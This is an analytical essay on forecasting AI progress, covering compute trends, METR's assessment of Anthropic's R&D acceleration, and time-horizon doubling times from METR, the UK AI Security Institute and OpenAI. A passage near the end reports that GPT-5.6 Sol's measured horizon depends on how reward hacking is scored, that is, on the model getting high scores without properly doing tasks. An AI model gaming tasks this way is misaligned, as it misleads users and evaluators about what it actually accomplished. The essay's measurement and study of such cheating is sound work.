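Nagy and colleagues, and later Lafond and colleagues, found that despite this advantage in principle, experience curves tend to forecast only about as well as extrapolation over time when production grows smoothly. Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts even gave the experience curve the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. An earlier study by Stephan Alberth, however, found experience curves vastly superior.

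Their formula for the forecast error also shows what happens when production growth changes:

error variance = K² × [t + (t²/m) × f² / (p² + v)]

K is now the size of the yearly shocks that production does not explain, m is the number of past yearly changes and t is the lead time. Cumulative production grows at an average rate of p in the past and f in the future, and v is the variance of its past growth. If growth is steady throughout, the formula reduces to the one for the random walk. If production grows twice as fast in the future as in the past, the second term quadruples. For a forecast five years ahead from five years of steady history, the variance then rises from 10K² to 25K². The experience curve is therefore least certain when production departs from its old trend, which is also when a forecaster would most want to use it. Uneven production in the past helps because it gives a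 better estimate of ω.

The method also requires that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues note that falling costs can instead cause production to rise, since a cheaper product sells more, and that other researchers have found technologies improving with little growth in production. They consider extrapolation over time just as good for an ordinary forecast, and more convenient. The experience curve is more useful for estimating the effect of a policy that raises production.

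### The computing power behind AI models

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and Compute*, which found that the computing power, or compute, used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 systems for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Over five years, the two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of about 200.

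The compute in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the rest of the growth has to come from increased spending.

| Compute doubles every | Growth in spending per year | From $10 million to $1 billion | From $10 million to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 8.2 times | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
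| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 years | 11 years |

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made this argument in a 2022 Georgetown University report, also titled *AI and Compute*. They concluded that the 3.4-month trend was unsustainable because of its cost, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together.

Their argument was sound, but the fast growth ended well before anyone ran out of money. The system that used the most compute in the 2018 analysis was AlphaGo Zero, a program from October 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from May 2020, used at most about twice as much. A doubling time of 3.4 months would have increased compute more than 500-fold over the same period. GPT-3 probably cost only a few million dollars to train, and developers spent far more on later models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that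 the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

The choice of data therefore seems to explain most of the revision. The 2018 fit followed only the results that used the most compute, and ended with a system far above the rest. Sevilla and colleagues included many more ordinary systems, and put the very large ones that appeared from late 2015 on a separate line, which doubled about every ten months. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, which means it doubled every five to six months. If the main explanation were that spending had reached its limit, compute growth should have slowed after 2022, when training runs became a serious expense.

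The fast stretch also had a real cause that couldn't last. In 2012 researchers usually trained a model on a handful of graphics chips, and over the next few years they learned to use hundreds at once. While they were catching up with the hardware already available, compute could grow much faster than it could afterwards. A forecaster who split the trend into its inputs in 2018 could have spotted this temporary cause without knowing how much AI companies would eventually be willing to spend.

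### Anthropic's faster year

A more recent case is harder to judge because most of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what its staff found during 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Since October 2025, the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

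METR concludes from the index and other evidence that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimated speedup depends on when the faster growth began. Suppose that in the 12 months after October 2025, the score rose as much as it would have in 1.9 years at the old rate. If the change came six months later, the first half of that period contributed 0.5 years' worth of progress and the second half contributed 1.4, which is 2.8 times the old rate. If the change came six months earlier, the faster rate was only 1.6 times the old one. An interval that treats the date as known leaves out this uncertainty.

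It also depends on the unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) traces the 1.7 figure to Anthropic's technical report for Haiku 5.5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, with only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old rate.

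METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's compute use was growing, but it was also growing before October 2025, and an input has to grow faster than before to explain a faster rate. METR had access to training compute figures for many parts of the company's work.

### How much of it AI explains

METR roughly estimates that 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast. METR calls this estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The faster growth may therefore have started for a different reason than the one that sustains it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that covers AI risk,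 reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster to the same degree. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows why. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged,

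overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Speeding up 55% of the work 12-fold only doubles the overall pace. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the pace could not exceed 2.2 times the original. For the speed-up to keep growing, AI has to take over more kinds of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own use of AI, suggests that AI is automating research unevenly. Among research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that the company's agents could complete by themselves rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks staff chose to hand over.

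AI differs from the inputs in the earlier examples because better models can speed up work on their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This assumes that the rate will keep rising, but a year of faster growth is much weaker evidence for that than for a higher rate. Each round of improvement also has to overcome whatever makes the next one harder. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

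Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It was still free to publish its main conclusions, and McCandlish said many of them matched his own.

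### Other readings of the same scores

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that Mythos, which came from a much larger training run, gave a one-off jump in ability. According to 80,000 Hours, allowing for such a jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Anthropic had put its earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above it. Growth at 1.9 times that rate would add about 12 extra points in a year. Take away the jump and about 6 are left, for a speed-up of 1.5. (Anthropic's earlier trend ran to February 2026, so it already included a few months of the faster period.)

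Ord's reading is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because one unusually large run can produce a jump even if compute grows no faster on average. However, if growth had returned to its old rate after a jump, adding newer models should have lowered the estimated speed-up, but adding the latest three raised it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that Anthropic had redacted all the evidence except the scores, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

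Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. METR says this could mean either that Anthropic was catching up or that it had tuned its models less to the tests. A company that is catching up should slow down when it reaches the frontier, but Anthropic's newest internal models are better than anything available to the public, and there is no sign of a slowdown in them. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

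METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up ratio too high without changing the recent rate. If the normal rate were a quarter higher than METR's baseline, for example, the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 1.9, but a forecaster projecting the recent rate would get the same result. The baseline matters for judging how far growth might fall back. Cotra notes that Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which partly protects against a low baseline.

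According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. Their explanation need not contradict METR, which ruled out training compute but not every kind of spending. The two explanations also overlap, because companies pay for the AI that does their research.

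By OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices it charges customers, 62% more than in September. If usage kept growing at that rate, it would reach almost $800,000 a day within a year. One month's growth is a poor basis for a trend, and running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges. Still, if the speed-up depends on each researcher using ever more AI, it can continue only with cheaper models or a larger budget.

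Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* mentions further possibilities, including developers training their models to do well on the benchmarks. Like Epoch's index, the AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. It could also understate progress. METR found that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and 80,000 Hours adds that growth in AI's mathematics scores has hardly sped up even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

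### OpenAI's index

OpenAI has published a comparable figure for its own models. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

The difference is only 17%, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI has sped up. Epoch's figure covers the best models from any company, over a period that overlaps with OpenAI's and falls after the general speed-up of 2024. To compare OpenAI's result with METR's, a forecaster would need OpenAI's rate before August 2025, measured with the same index.

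The recent rates can be compared more directly, although the two companies' indices may use different scales. If Anthropic's old trend was about 13.6 points a year, a rate 1.9 times as high is about 26. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI use alone had doubled Anthropic's pace, we might expect OpenAI's rate to be closer to 26 than to 16. This is some evidence against extending Anthropic's rate to the whole industry.

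### The boost from reinforcement learning

The general speed-up in 2024 may have a temporary cause. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found mainly to reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for solving problems. Developers had previously used little compute for it, so they could increase that amount many times over without a much larger total budget.

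Josh You of Epoch AI explained in *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025) why this could not continue for long. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of all training compute, its compute can grow only as fast as the total. If it starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year, it reaches half of the total in less than nine months. After that, its share can at most double. If the growth in reinforcement learning compute caused the faster progress, the trend should then slow, probably in 2026 or 2027.

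OpenAI has since released data that support the first part of this argument. The data show how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore seems to have come almost entirely from later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and from the switch to reasoning models.

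But the expected slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. In September Epoch's index was still rising far faster than before 2024, and OpenAI's was rising slightly faster than Epoch's. Pretraining had also begun to improve again with GPT-5.3, and had made a large leap by GPT-6.2. One input seems to have started contributing again as the easy gains from another were running out, much as chipmakers turned to new materials when they could no longer thin the gate oxide.

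The data on pretraining come only from OpenAI, which admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact. The evidence also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning was still contributing in 2026, so its boost may not have ended yet. A forecaster who expects the boost to end should lower the forecast for 2027, but by less than reinforcement learning's full contribution, because renewed gains from pretraining could replace part of it.

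## AI time horizons: doubling in seven months, four months or three

Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the published doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from about seven months to about 3.6 months. Anyone forecasting in between had to decide how much weight to give the faster growth.

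### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues published the seven-month doubling time in March 2025. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, they also mentioned that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but they had very few models to go on. Over a year, a horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and 16-fold if it doubles every three.

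Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. METR's fit to data since 2024, on the same set of tasks, later gave a still shorter doubling time of 109 days.

The starting point probably explains much of the difference. On the original tasks, the horizon was 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, so there was hardly any progress for half a year. OpenAI's o1 then reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. The horizon therefore doubled about every 180 days if we count from November 2023, but about every 97 days if we count from May 2024. A fit that starts in January 2024 leaves out the older GPT-4, so it begins near the end of the pause.

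In January 2026 METR added its three fits on the revised tasks (TH1.1), which gave doubling times from 196.5 days down to 88.6. On the original tasks, the fit since 2019 had a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. That interval assumes a constant rate over the whole period, so it doesn't rule out a recent change to a doubling time of four months.

By spring most people were using doubling times near four months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) used 4 to 4.5 months. In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and in June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months. All three figures come from METR's measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In November Newsroom America's *METR's Updated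 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) even gave four months as the finding of METR's original plot.

On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, using TH1.1 together with a new set of tasks, TH2. At that rate, time horizons double 3.3 times a year and grow almost exactly tenfold, the same annual growth as in the title of the forum post ten months earlier. TH2 includes some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. The update covers only publicly available models, so it leaves out the internal models that raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

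| Date | Source | Doubling time | Rate (doublings per year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 7 months | 1.7 | Models since 2019 |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | 135 days | 2.7 | 2025 only |
| January 2026 | METR | 196.5, 130.8 or 88.6 days | 1.9, 2.8 or 4.1 | Since 2019, 2023 or 2024 |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | 4 to 4.5 months | 2.7 to 3.0 | METR's horizons |
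| May 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 2.9 | METR's 80% horizons |
| November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 3.3 | TH1.1 and TH2 |

The January fit since 2019 was 44% slower than the November rate, the fit since 2023 was 16% slower and the fit since 2024 was 24% faster. The average of the slowest and fastest rates, 2.99 doublings a year, was only 10% slower. This mildly supports blending, but the November figure is partly based on the same TH1.1 tasks, so the test is not fully independent.

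METR's main caveat, given in the update's title, is that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models also did much worse on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A short doubling time on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be weak evidence of how fast models are improving at choosing a research direction, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

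Extending the scale to longer tasks adds another uncertainty, because each doubling of human time need not add the same difficulty for AI, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes showed. Nguyen and Fithian recommend interpreting time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks.

### Forecasts that had to choose a rate

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest measured time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Extrapolating the long-run rate gave a little under 20 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She predicted 24 hours instead because the trend might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

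Cotra's median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of December implied a doubling every 174 days from Opus 4.5's release. On the original tasks, METR's doubling times were 196 days since 2019 and 109 days since 2024. A weighted average of those two growth rates matches Cotra's median if the recent one gets only about a sixth of the weight. Extrapolating the recent rate alone gives 62 hours, well above her 80th percentile, so her forecast implied less than a one-in-five chance that the recent rate would continue.

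Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but she did not take that number literally. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. AI agents had also produced some very precisely specified programs, including a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

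Going from 12 hours in early February to 100 hours by the end of December requires a doubling every 108 days, or about 3.5 months, which is very close to METR's November figure. Her correction therefore looks reasonable, although it depends on the 12-hour starting point.

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake in its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, which assumed that growth would keep accelerating. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the project's chart for METR-style software tasks showed AI completing tasks that take people several months by about now, and more than a year by the end of 2027. Even if the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have grown to only about 74 hours, or roughly two working weeks, by late November. The scenario was at least two doublings too high on METR's scale.

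The project nevertheless brought its dates forward because of METR's November report on Anthropic. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now thinks that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would also be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. They now disagree mainly about whether faster research will raise the rate again, rather than about METR's doubling time.

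Greenblatt has erred in both directions on the pace of AI progress. Before August 2025 he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 138 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times at Anthropic. The comparison is loose because METR studied one company and did not attribute all of that company's speed-up to AI.

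The forum post that estimated tenfold annual growth also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as the boost from reinforcement learning ran out. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet, but one could still come in the year left in the forecast.

### Why 2026 is a weak test

The 2026 readings should show which January rate gave the best forecasts. The next table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1 and uses each rate to forecast the horizons of three later models. It dates GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June, seven months after Opus 4.5.

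| Model | METR's reading | Forecast at 196.5 days | Forecast at 130.8 days | Forecast at 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | 6.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.3 hours | 10.5 hours | 14.4 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | 11 hours | 16 hours | 28 hours |

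Opus 4.6's estimate was above all three forecasts, but its interval includes all three too. METR later corrected its curve fitting, which would lower the starting point and the forecasts by up to 20%, but the forecasts would still lie within the interval. The interval spans 3.6 doublings. The slowest and fastest January rates differ by 2.26 doublings a year, so their forecasts would take about 19 months to differ by that much.

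In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, from only two months earlier. He concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR made the same point about Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

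The noise comes mainly from a shortage of long tasks. A benchmark can locate a model's limit only if it contains enough tasks that the model fails. When METR added more long tasks in January 2026, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6 it was 5.5 times, because that model solved many of the long tasks.

The measured horizon also depends on which long tasks the suite contains. A 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With only a few tasks near a model's limit, replacing a couple of easy ones with hard ones could change the measured horizon considerably.

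Mythos Preview's reading of at least 16 hours, almost twice the slowest forecast, gives some support to the faster rates. But METR tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same long tasks, so if those tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest, both readings are too high. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tests could still measure much more progress at 80% reliability, where Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours. That makes the 80% series more useful for the newest models, even though people quote it less.

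METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how cheating is scored. METR normally runs each task six times and checks the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Several people review the suspicious runs and may change the scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strictest treatment of cheating gave a horizon of 11 hours, another gave 71 and the most lenient gave more than 270. The 11-hour estimate matches the slowest January rate and falls below Cotra's 20th percentile. The 71-hour estimate is two and a half times the fastest forecast and exceeds her 80th percentile.

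The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at METR's November rate. Adding more long tasks would not resolve it. A forecaster who wants to know what a model can usefully do should probably count cheating as failure, since a user would not get the result they asked for. But if the model could have completed the task honestly, counting that as failure would understate its ability.

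METR also does not measure every leading model. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no published horizons, and it warns against treating its chart as complete. If a missing model would have set a record, the frontier series stays flat for too long and then seems to jump.

Time horizons may become less useful for very long tasks. METR wants each task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra argues that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people cannot usefully share the fixing of one small bug, but a month-long project usually splits into parts. In an extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size by dividing it among copies of itself. Its horizon would then rise suddenly without any change in the trend of its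 underlying ability.

Cotra doubts that splitting a long project into smaller tasks would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task by how long it takes a large team instead of one person. Many month-long projects would then count as much shorter tasks, so the doubling time would change again.

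### Cyberattacks as a second case

The UK AI Security Institute has similarly revised its estimate of the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raised the rate from 1.5 to 2.6 doublings a year. Two models tested after that scored above both trends.

Those two scores help less in choosing between the rates than they seem to. If both trends start from the same point, the faster one is only 1.2 times as high as the slower one after three months, and 2.1 times after a year. A score far above both trends within a few months could come from a one-off jump, a rate faster than either, or noise.

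The institute's series is more useful as a check on METR's. A fault in METR's tasks would not affect the institute's scores, so the similar pattern makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks explains the whole speed-up. The similarity is weak evidence about other kinds of work, because both series measure technical tasks with clear success criteria and the same companies' models set the records in both.

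### Success on real research tasks

Ramez Naam objects that none of these benchmarks measure what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents complete research tasks of different lengths. Naam uses these figures to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long.

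Witkin quotes METR's own paper on how its tasks differ from ordinary work: a computer can score every task, the AI does not have to deal with other agents, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR has also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it.

The human times differ as well. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. That would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, which could come from the messiness of real requests. A constant gap of 33 times would delay the forecast by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's November rate, without changing the doubling time.

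Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check over a longer period. Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Their October rate on the longer tasks was higher than their March rate on tasks half as long, so their horizon at 23% success had more than doubled in seven months.

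We can estimate the 50% and 80% horizons by placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing an S-shaped curve like METR's through the two points. For the last two rows of the table, we assume, only for illustration, that 15% of requests are impossible as written, and we measure success on the others.

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
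|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% success on possible requests | 65 minutes | 3.5 hours | 4.1 months |
| 80% success on possible requests | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7.3 months |

So at 80% success the data support Naam, but at 50% the horizon grew only somewhat more slowly than METR's. The two results differ because the success curve became flatter, meaning that agents improved a great deal on long tasks but not much on short ones. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, while in October it reduced them by only 37%.

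Both 80% estimates are extrapolations from tasks of two to eight hours, where no success rate was above 46%, so they are much less certain than the 50% estimates. They are also very sensitive to impossible requests. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but on only 59% to reach 50%. Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and says that the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. In this calculation, however, the adjustment shortens the 80% doubling time from 19 months to about seven.

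The mix of tasks can change too. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between August and October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. If monitoring training runs (79% success) replaced writing code to run finished models (25%) in a fifth of all tasks, the overall success rate would rise by 11 percentage points even if the agents didn't improve. That is about half the rise OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

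A change in the mix could also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder and vaguer work, so the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this by giving different models the same tasks. OpenAI could similarly have its current agents repeat a fixed sample of requests from March, or it could publish success rates for each task length within each kind of work.

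For now, Naam has strong evidence that benchmark horizons are much longer than horizons on real research. The evidence that real horizons grow much more slowly is weaker, because it covers a few months at one company and depends on the success level. The 80% result still matters, though, because someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised cares more about reliability than about the longest task it completes half the time.

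### Choosing the series

All of these trends measure how long a task AI can complete, but extrapolating them gives very different dates for reaching the same task length. The next table extends several of them to tasks of 167 hours, about one working month.

| Series | Starting point | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% success | 12 hours, February 2026 | 3.6 months | March 2027 |
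| METR, 50% success | 12 hours, February 2026 | 196.5 days | February 2028 |
| METR, 80% success | 4 hours, March 2026 | 4.2 months | February 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours, October 2026 | 5.0 months | May 2029 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success on possible requests | 34 minutes, October 2026 | 7.3 months | October 2031 |
| OpenAI's tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes, October 2026 | 19 months | 2041 |

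For METR's 50% horizon, replacing the November rate with the slowest January rate delays the milestone by 11 months. Keeping the November rate but switching to OpenAI's tasks at 50% success delays it by 18 months, to September 2028. Using those tasks' own rate as well raises the delay to 26 months, to May 2029. At 80% success the delay could be more than ten years. The last two rows extend a seven-month trend for 5 and 14 years, so their dates are not serious forecasts, but they show that the milestone's date depends heavily on the choice of tasks and success rate as well as on METR's doubling time.

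The Epoch Capabilities Index offers another way to estimate doubling times. Naam describes a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the best models implies a doubling every 130 days, OpenAI's 16.4 points a year on its internal version implies 111 days, and Anthropic's roughly 26 points a year implies 70. The three indices may not use the same scale, and the rule might not hold for longer tasks. Still, the range is nearly as wide as the one between METR's January fits, but it comes from following different companies' models instead of choosing different starting years.

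Marcus notes that Mythos Preview, which looked alarming on METR's chart, was close to the existing trend on Epoch's broader index. A forecaster interested in software agents could reasonably give METR's result more weight, while one interested in general ability should be more cautious about it. For predicting when AI could take over AI research, OpenAI's internal tasks are closer to the actual work than either benchmark. However, the record is short, and OpenAI both selects the tasks and estimates the success rates.
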